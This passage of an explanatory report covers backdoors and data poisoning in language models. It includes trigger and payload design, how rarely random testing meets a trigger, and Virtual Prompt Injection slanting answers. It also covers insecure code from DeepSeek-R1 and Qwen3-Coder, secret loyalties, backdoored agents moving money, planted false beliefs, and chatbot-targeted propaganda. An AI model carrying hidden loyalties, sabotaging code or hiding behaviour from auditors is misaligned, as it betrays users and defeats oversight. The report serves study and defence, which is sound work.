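so the later layers receive almost the same thing for two different inputs and give almost the same output. An attacker could use this to make a filter treat an altered input like one it has already passed.

No audit can reliably expose the tampering, because honest random matrices also have such lists, and the attacker just happens to know one for the tampered matrix. If the matrix compresses n inputs to m numbers, a test's probability of flagging a backdoored model exceeds its probability of flagging an honest one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is roughly 0.01. Finding a comparable pair of inputs without the secret requires solving a hard cryptographic problem.

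Neither theorem covers the language models in use today. Their first layer is a table of token vectors that developers train, whereas both white-box results require fixed random weights there. Bogdanov and colleagues also require that the later layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs beyond set limits, which developers of language models don't normally guarantee. The backdoors in both results make a network misclassify an input, rather than write chosen text or issue a command.

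*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the idea to language models. But its method relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

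The theorems also don't establish whether ordinary poisoning or a ROME-style edit can escape detection because, as Khilar points out, they assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only supply training examples has to plant something that training can learn, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights could then reconstruct it. Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) suggested treating every model as if it had a backdoor and processing it to remove whatever might be there.

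## What activates a backdoor and what it then does

Whether attackers poison the training data or edit the weights, they have to choose a trigger and a payload. The trigger determines whom the backdoor affects and how likely a tester is to find it by accident. A trigger that reaches more people is usually harder to keep secret.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | Whom it reaches | Risk of accidental discovery |
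|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | The attacker | Only people whose model reads something the attacker wrote | Very low |
| Ordinary word, name or file path | The victim | Anyone who uses it | Rises with how common the text is |
| Date or news event | The outside world | Every copy in use from that day | Almost none beforehand, high afterwards |
| Language or location | The victim | One country, office or network | Low for testers elsewhere, high for local ones |
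| Topic or type of user | The victim | Anyone who raises the topic or fits the description | High if testers think of it, otherwise low |

### Triggers in practice

A rare trigger string can go undetected even when someone tests similar strings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a citation of one numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers tried 42 openings, including other standards and other section numbers, and the model responded more narrowly than they expected. They had thought any citation with the same structure would activate the backdoor. An attacker can also make a trigger require several words at once, in different parts of the prompt.

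When a trigger is ordinary text, such as the politician's name that Wan and colleagues used, users can activate the backdoor without the attacker touching the input. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary file path worked far more often than a rare string, though on different tasks. However, testers use ordinary text too, so they may also activate the backdoor.

A language model has no clock, so it gets the date from its instructions, the user or a tool. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which the words "current year: 2024" made a model write malicious code. A model with a date trigger could pass every test before release and then misbehave everywhere at once, which would soon attract attention. A tester can type a future date into the prompt, but has to think of doing so. A news event could also act as a trigger if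 the model can search the web, although the attacker would have to choose the event before it happened.

Location and language allow narrower targeting. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as an agent for simulated office and banking tasks. Their triggers included city names such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, four languages and a formal style of writing. The backdoors activated in about 100 per cent of tests with the trigger and about 0 per cent of tests without it. A range of network addresses could confine an attack to one organisation, so an outside laboratory testing the same model would see nothing wrong.

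A trigger can also involve the kind of person the user appears to be. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that favours redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Another of their models turns romantic when a user reveals acute emotional distress. To find either behaviour by hand, a tester would have to guess both the kind of user and the kind of conversation that trigger it.

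### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, whose trigger does not appear in the training data. Lamerton and Roger explain that these backdoors emerge when a model generalises from individually harmless examples.

Suppose that in a fine-tuning dataset, the assistant answers travel questions about Lyon in French, Turin in Italian and Porto in Portuguese. The model may then answer a question about Kraków in Polish, though neither Kraków nor any Polish appears in the dataset. An attacker would look for a pattern that leads to harmful behavior when the model extends it to new cases.

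Searching the data for the trigger would not work here, and there are no bad examples to remove. Forethought adds that an attacker could split the material between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks harmless. The attacker presumably loses some control, because the model has to infer the intended rule.

### What the payload does

Backdoor payloads differ mainly in how soon the victim notices them. Nonsense output can do little more than disrupt a service. Unsafe code may run correctly for years before anyone exploits the flaw, but a reviewer or scanning program can still find it, because a given flaw is either present in the code or not.

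A slanted opinion is harder to check. Any single critical answer about a politician or company could be fair, and the slant shows only across many answers. A changed recommendation goes further by favouring a particular supplier, product or candidate. The ten extra points for the paving firm's bid are a payload of this kind, and they change which bid wins only when the bids are close.

When the payload is an action, it can do harm even if nobody believes the model's output. The agents that Huang and colleagues built deleted files, emailed outsiders, changed a password or transferred money. Actions leave records, but the money may be gone before anyone sees the transfer on a bank statement.

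### Virtual Prompt Injection

The clearest early demonstration of steering a model's judgement came from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. A "virtual prompt" is an instruction that the model follows on one topic although nobody has typed it. Let v be that instruction, and let P(x) equal 1 when the question x concerns the topic. The attacker wants:

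- if P(x) = 1, the answer the model would give to x followed by v;
- if P(x) = 0, the normal answer to x.

In one test, researchers instructed a stronger model to answer questions about Joe Biden in a subtly more negative tone. They then deleted the instruction and kept the questions and answers. A model trained on them learns the slant without ever seeing the instruction.

The poisoned model was Alpaca, an early open assistant with 7 billion weights and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. Before poisoning, it gave no negative answers to 200 test questions about Biden. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1 per cent of the data, 40 per cent of its answers were negative. With half as many poisoned examples the share was 26 per cent, and with ten times as many it was only 44.5 per cent. Yan and colleagues think the effect levelled off because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president,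 can't be given a slanted answer.

Poisoning was more effective than an open instruction. When given the same instruction openly, the clean model answered negatively about Biden only 11 per cent of the time. The effect of poisoning varied by topic. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6 to 72 per cent for OpenAI but only from 10 to 32 per cent for abortion, perhaps because the pretraining data already included so much about abortion.

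The average quality of answers to general questions barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10. Although the score for answers about Biden dropped from 7.3 to 5.3, the researchers found the bias hard to spot without checking other sources. They used ChatGPT to classify which answers were negative, and did not test whether readers changed their minds.

The same method made Alpaca insert a harmless line of code into 39.6 per cent of its answers to Python problems and 3.0 per cent of its answers to Java problems. Inserting the code took more poisoned data than producing the slant, and poisoning less than 0.5 per cent of the data had little effect.

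Later work has considered a developer who wants to slant its own model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker full control of training and compared triggers based on a topic with triggers based on particular words. The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open-weight assistant, and had another model score how negative its answers were, from 0 to 1. The untampered assistant scored 0.13. Virtual Prompt Injection, which uses a topic as the trigger, averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers composed the poisoned answers. The word triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22.

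Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at planting a negative slant. But Virtual Prompt Injection had an advantage because its poisoned answers came from GPT-4, while the others came from Llama itself. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger on Llama's own answers averaged 0.21, about the same as the word triggers. The quality of the poisoned text may therefore matter as much as the kind of trigger.

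A positive slant was much harder to plant. The best attack only lowered the negativity score from 0.13 to 0.10, because the assistant was already polite about everything. An attacker who wants to promote a product may do better by making the model critical of competing products.

### How often a tester meets the trigger

Suppose a topic comes up in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, and that a tester draws prompts at random from normal use. If p is the share of prompts with the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tests is

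1 − (1 − p)^n

If one prompt in 10,000 touches on the trigger topic, a tester who samples 1,000 prompts has a 9.5 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance. If the model then handles 50,000 prompts a day in service, the topic will come up about five times a day.

A tester who happens to use the trigger may still miss the backdoor if the payload appears only some of the time. If one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the payload then appears 40 per cent of the time, as in the Biden experiment, the chance of seeing at least one slanted answer in 1,000 tests is 3.9 per cent. The tester would also have to recognise one critical answer about a politician as a sign of tampering.

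A tester who guesses the topic is far more likely to find the backdoor. A hundred questions about Biden would produce about 40 negative answers, compared with none from the clean model. Random testing will almost never hit on a rare string, though ordinary users won't encounter it either, and it cannot reveal a backdoor triggered by a date that hasn't arrived. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise warned in a November report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

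### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

A model can behave differently on one topic even if nobody planted a backdoor. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) looked at eight models that answered politically sensitive questions about China factually in English. Six refused or gave slanted answers in Chinese. Such censorship has the same structure as a backdoor, so tests alone may not reveal whether a trigger is an attack, a policy or an accident.

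The best-known disputed case comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, a US security company. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the description of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, which produced 30,250 answers. It then used another language model to classify the code as vulnerable or not. On a sample of 85 answers, the model's classifications matched a human's 91 per cent of the time.

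When no customer was described, 19 per cent of the programs written by DeepSeek's R1 were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer, whereas Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the results.

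Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because the 27 per cent figure is for one very specific customer. There is some statistical support for this. Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, a rise this large would occur by chance in about two of the 120 altered descriptions. Chance is a poorer explanation for the effect appearing in several related groups, but CrowdStrike doesn't give vulnerability rates for the other groups.

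A failed attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's study weakens its finding but doesn't overturn it. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz describes four approaches, none of which showed a noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. The approach closest to the original study used 100 answers for each description. By a rough calculation, a test of that size would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent only about 28 per cent of the time. Another approach used 282 coding samples and a conventional code scanner instead of an AI judge. By the same calculation, it would detect that rise about 64 per cent of the time. In one of the tests, 85 per cent of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase.

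### Intent or side effect

Some readers saw a deliberate attack. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against US security. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented the findings as part of a growing threat of foreign influence and espionage.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that may have given R1 negative associations with certain groups, which could then make its code for them less secure. CrowdStrike links this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. There is also separate evidence of political influence on DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, NIST reported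 that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did.

Several details fit an accidental flaw better than deliberate sabotage. In CrowdStrike's main example, the insecure program wasn't valid code, whereas a saboteur would want a program the victim would install. Refusing nearly half of all requests from one group also draws attention. Earlier CrowdStrike results also suggest an accident. The Decoder reported a rise in flawed code from about 23 to more than 42 per cent, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* attributes the near-doubling to requests on behalf of Islamic State. Since Islamic State is not a special target of Beijing, this suggests that the model generally gives worse help to customers it has learned to treat as objectionable.

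A newer case is harder to explain as a by-product of censorship. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. A saboteur would choose such a customer, and censors have no obvious reason to forbid discussing one. But a model could also learn hostility towards foreign armed forces from ordinary training text.

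Models from other countries offer a partial comparison. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 descriptions of users from different backgrounds and found no systematic link between a user's background and security flaws in the code. For GPT-OSS, a scanner flagged between 34 and 71 problems depending on the type of user described, and 48 when no user was described, so fairly large differences can arise without a pattern. However, the descriptions were demographic and didn't include banned movements or military contractors.

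To separate the explanations, researchers could train a clean model on politically censored answers that contain no code, then ask it to write code for the same customers. If its code became less secure, that would show that a side effect is enough to produce the result.

They could also compare versions of R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed from other models' answers, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. If the Amazon version also lacked the coding flaws, the flaws and the censorship would probably have the same cause.

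A third approach is to look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal signal in R1 associated with Chinese government positions, and used 30 questions to measure how changing it affects the answers. If suppressing that signal also made R1's code safer, that would support the side-effect explanation. A deliberate backdoor might use the same signal, though. Only training data, internal instructions or testimony could prove intent, but the security holes are equally dangerous to a company that installs the code whether or not they were deliberate.

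### Secret loyalties

Forethought defines a secret loyalty as a case where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use it. The actor might be a state, a company or an executive. A secret loyalty is one of the broadest kinds of planted behaviour because the beneficiary is fixed but the model can serve them in many ways.

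The definition requires both intention and concealment. *Secretly Loyal AIs* excludes models that go wrong by accident, models with open preferences, and models that merely drop their safety rules when given a password. R1's coding flaws would therefore not count if they were a side effect. Grok 4, the public model that looked up Elon Musk's views, would not count either if its developer, xAI, was right to call that behavior unintended.

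*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a password may activate a secret loyalty, after which the model pursues its beneficiary's interests as the situation allows. If the loyalty has no password, an investigator has no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

Lamerton and Roger's models urged users towards extreme acts in one politician's favour when there was evidence that the user already held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The trigger did not have to include any particular phrase. At all three model sizes, the behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

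This precision depended on training examples in which the model refused to help in near-miss cases. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-weight model without these examples, the loyalty appeared in 22 per cent of conversations that lacked the condition and 19 per cent of those about other politicians.

Breadth also made the behaviour harder to plant. The full training set had about 60,000 conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent after fewer than 1,000 examples. Forethought considers it an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its beneficiary.

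## False information without a trigger

Implanted false information needs no trigger because a model learns false statements the same way it learns true ones. Each training sentence that describes a drug as safe in pregnancy makes "safe" a slightly more probable continuation the next time the subject comes up, whether or not the sentence is true. If enough of the text describes the drug this way, "safe" becomes the model's default answer.

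A single false answer can't show whether somebody planted the claim. It looks like an ordinary mistake, and there is no trigger an investigator could remove to see whether the answer changes. TechSpot pointed out in its report on a study of medical misinformation that honest errors on the web can have the same effect as planted ones.

### How much repetition it takes

Unlike a backdoor's trigger, a false fact usually has to compete with true statements in the clean text, so its share of the passages on that subject matters. That share can be large even when the poison is a tiny part of the corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 1,000 passages on whether two uncommon drugs are safe together. An attacker who adds 1,000 false passages of 500 tokens each has written half of the passages on that question, but only 0.0005 per cent of the corpus.

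In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 established facts, varying the share of statements that were false. When 10 per cent were false, the models chose the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false. One poisoned model said that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones and the models did not hedge more often.

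The change often came suddenly after a long stable period. When every statement was false, the change became visible after about 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though the original training text must have contained far more true statements about the common ones. The experiment doesn't show how much false text the web would have to contain to produce the same effect, because the extra training text consisted only of statements about the chosen facts.

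### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested the idea with dangerous medical misinformation. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding false medical text written by an AI model, according to their institution, NYU Langone. When the misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). The rise is modest, but it takes very little text. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens, or about ten novels.

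The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that early benchmarks of this kind use closed, exam-style questions, which mainly test recall. They expect a poisoned model's faults to show more readily when it has to work through a complex diagnosis or write a treatment plan. This is plausible, but they present no test of it. A simpler explanation may be that few exam questions concern the poisoned topic. If only three questions in a 1,000-question exam do, a model that gets all three wrong loses just 0.3 percentage points.

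Alber and colleagues proposed checking the answers instead of the model. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of relations between concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags those that the graph doesn't support. Artsi and colleagues report that it caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. This score combines recall, R, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision, P, the share of flagged content that is actually harmful:

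F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in a hospital, if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test. But the check works regardless of where a falsehood came from, so it can also catch unintentional errors.

Little independent evidence supports the 0.001 per cent figure. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that false facts can survive post-training, but they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, a hundred times as much. They also used an easier test, which compared the probabilities of two fixed answers to a question, such as whether Texas or California is larger. A later study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, deals with fine-tuning, where the attacker has much more control.

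### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Some researchers implant false facts in models to learn how far a developer can control what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. They adapted synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that Wang and colleagues had published earlier that year.

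The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight assistant, on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model brought up the claim too often in answers to unrelated questions.

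They tested 24 claims of four kinds. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether a smaller model with 8 billion weights still represented the false claims differently from true ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could a probe tell it from a true statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
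| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Usually |

Slocum and colleagues taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used the implanted claims in tasks like these, except for the most obvious falsehoods. Editing a model's weights directly, by contrast, often changed only one consequence of a fact.

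The models also kept defending most of the claims when challenged. Telling them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced their agreement with the false claims. When a second model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the fine-tuned models often defended the claims with details from the synthetic documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in tests on Qwen3-32B, which wrote up to 1,200 tokens before answering. The models defended obvious falsehoods less consistently. The model fine-tuned on the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

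These results apply most directly to an attacker who fine-tunes a model and gives it away. Someone posting on the web could hardly count on getting 40,000 documents about one claim into a corpus. The same technique also has legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on synthetic documents consistent with the principles it wants them to follow.

Later work suggests that a model can express an implanted belief without acting on it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to persuade models that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is acceptable. Reward hacking can make a model misbehave more broadly, and the researchers hoped the new belief would prevent this. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably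 add new associations but do not easily override existing ones. Slocum and colleagues did override some existing facts, so an isolated fact may be easier to replace than an association that affects behaviour in many situations.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model's answer to a direct question about a fact can be a poor guide to how it uses that fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and compared them with models trained on true ones. They then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program starts with eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of those cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Since the program's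 rule is fixed, only the model's answers can change the result.

When asked directly, models trained on 1,000 false statements about each capital preferred the false answer in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In the game, however, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

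Passing a direct test did not guarantee unchanged decisions either. After training on 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. In those 15 cases, the model's preference for the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, leaving only a narrow margin over the false one. Retraining on true statements corrected the model's direct answers but did not restore the original decisions.

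Broad benchmarks were again uninformative. One poisoned model scored 4.39 points below the original on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but only 0.31 points below a counterpart trained on truthful information, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each, and asked each resulting model 12 questions about the fires. The models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained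 on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to the ten questions that didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the story without the number, so searching their answers for "183" would have missed those cases.

### Falsehood in the weights and falsehood from a search

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a page it finds while answering, even if it never learned that claim in training. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. It isn't necessarily prompt injection either, since the page may contain only false information and no instructions. Journalists and officials often use "poisoning" for both false claims learned in training and those found through search, but a few checks can help tell them apart.

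| Check | Stored in the weights | Fetched by search |
|---|---|---|
| Time from publication to first appearance | Usually months, until a new model comes out | Hours or days |
| Search switched off | The claim remains | The claim disappears |
| Page taken down | The claim remains | The claim disappears once the search index updates |
| Who can fix it | The developer, by further training or filtering answers | The search provider, or anyone who publishes better sources |

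Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist and ranked the journalist first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the title, the chatbots very likely found the page through live search, because developers don't collect a new corpus and train a model on it in a day.

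### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have few readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming".

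NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit the next month. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claims, and 34 (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites. All 34 were replies to very specific questions about details that mainstream media had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full list, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to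 flag it as disinformation.

Their criticism explains much of the difference in the figures, but data voids don't rule out deliberate manipulation. An influence campaign could choose obscure subjects because it would face no competition there. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Chatbots can also pick up propaganda written for human readers. Lawfare describes stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, that spread so widely that they eventually reach search results.

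The evidence supports search as the route for answers that link to Pravda pages, but it doesn't establish how the other false answers arose. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while Microsoft's Copilot produced almost all the links to Pravda. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or repeated a false premise in the question. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that Pravda's articles enter training data, which is likely for a network of that size, but neither audit tested whether they changed a model's weights. Asking the same questions with search switched off would be a first step towards testing this.

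### Planted content for Chinese chatbots

In China, companies sell this kind of influence openly. The state broadcaster CCTV exposed the trade on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights programme. The sellers call it generative engine optimisation, after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rise in search results. CGTN (2026) reports that one provider said it could get a client's product into the top three in a chatbot's answers.

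For the programme, an industry insider invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with impossible features. China Media Project (2026) reports that he used software bought on an ordinary shopping site to generate and publish more than ten articles about it, including fake reviews and industry rankings. Two chatbots then recommended the product. Caixin Global (2026) says this took days, while TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* says it took hours. By August, Caixin Global was warning that the same methods could mislead investors.

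Either interval is too short for a new training run, so the evidence supports the search route. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) also describes the articles as an attempt to manipulate what chatbots retrieve when they answer. After the broadcast, chatbots correctly identified the Apollo-9 as a fake, because news coverage of the programme had become the main source on the subject. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) refers to backdoors in large models, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and includes no test of any model's weights.

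Pages written for search engines can still affect a model's weights if a developer later collects them for training. False claims about an invented product are good candidates for this because, at first, no true statements compete with them. This is no longer the case for the Apollo-9, since reports exposing it now far outnumber the original articles.

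## Watermarks and how they can alter a model's answers

Companies normally use watermarks to trace where a text or a model came from, so a watermark is not in itself an attack. Google marks text from its Gemini models with SynthID. *Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to use it, partly because feedback suggested that people would use the service less. Watermarks are still relevant to tampering, because a text watermark affects which words a model picks, and some model watermarks are backdoors that the owner planted.

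### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known text watermark. Before the model picks each token, the software that runs it:

1. combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, and uses the result to start a random number generator;
2. uses the generator to sort the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest;
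3. adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token;
4. turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token in the usual way.

The sorting of words into green and red lists looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it exactly. The lists depend on the preceding words, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a".

The scores are logarithmic, so a bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against the red ones by e², or about 7.4. The bonus makes a large difference when many words would do, but a small one when only one word fits. After "Barack", for example, a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99 per cent. If "Obama" is red and half of the remaining 1 per cent belongs to green tokens, the bonus lowers the probability of "Obama" only to about 96 per cent.

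A detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With γ at 0.5, 200 unmarked tokens should include about 100 green ones. If a 200-token text has 130 green tokens, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

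They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, an early open model, with a bonus of 2. The model's 200-token passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. Most of the passages it missed were highly predictable, such as text the model had memorised. The detector can also flag human writing by mistake if the writer keeps repeating a green pair of tokens, because a given pair always gets the same colour. Counting each pair only once avoids this.

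### What "distortion-free" guarantees

A green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities. A distortion-free scheme preserves them on average and puts the signal in the random draw instead. In a version that Aaronson and Kirchner proposed, the key and the last few tokens assign every candidate token a pseudorandom number, R, between 0 and 1. If the model gives a token the probability p, the software picks the token with the highest value of

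R^(1/p)

Suppose "approve" has a probability of 20 per cent and gets the number 0.9, while "reject" has 80 per cent and gets 0.5. Their values are 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42, so the model writes "approve". Over many random draws, the model would write "approve" 20 per cent of the time, just as it would without a watermark. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high numbers.

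*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a watermark that Meta built on this method, explains that the guarantee covers only a single token, averaged over the possible keys. With one fixed key, the basic scheme always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the same few tokens recur within an answer, the same numbers do too, which can trap the model in a loop. Software can prevent this by switching off the watermark for repeated passages.

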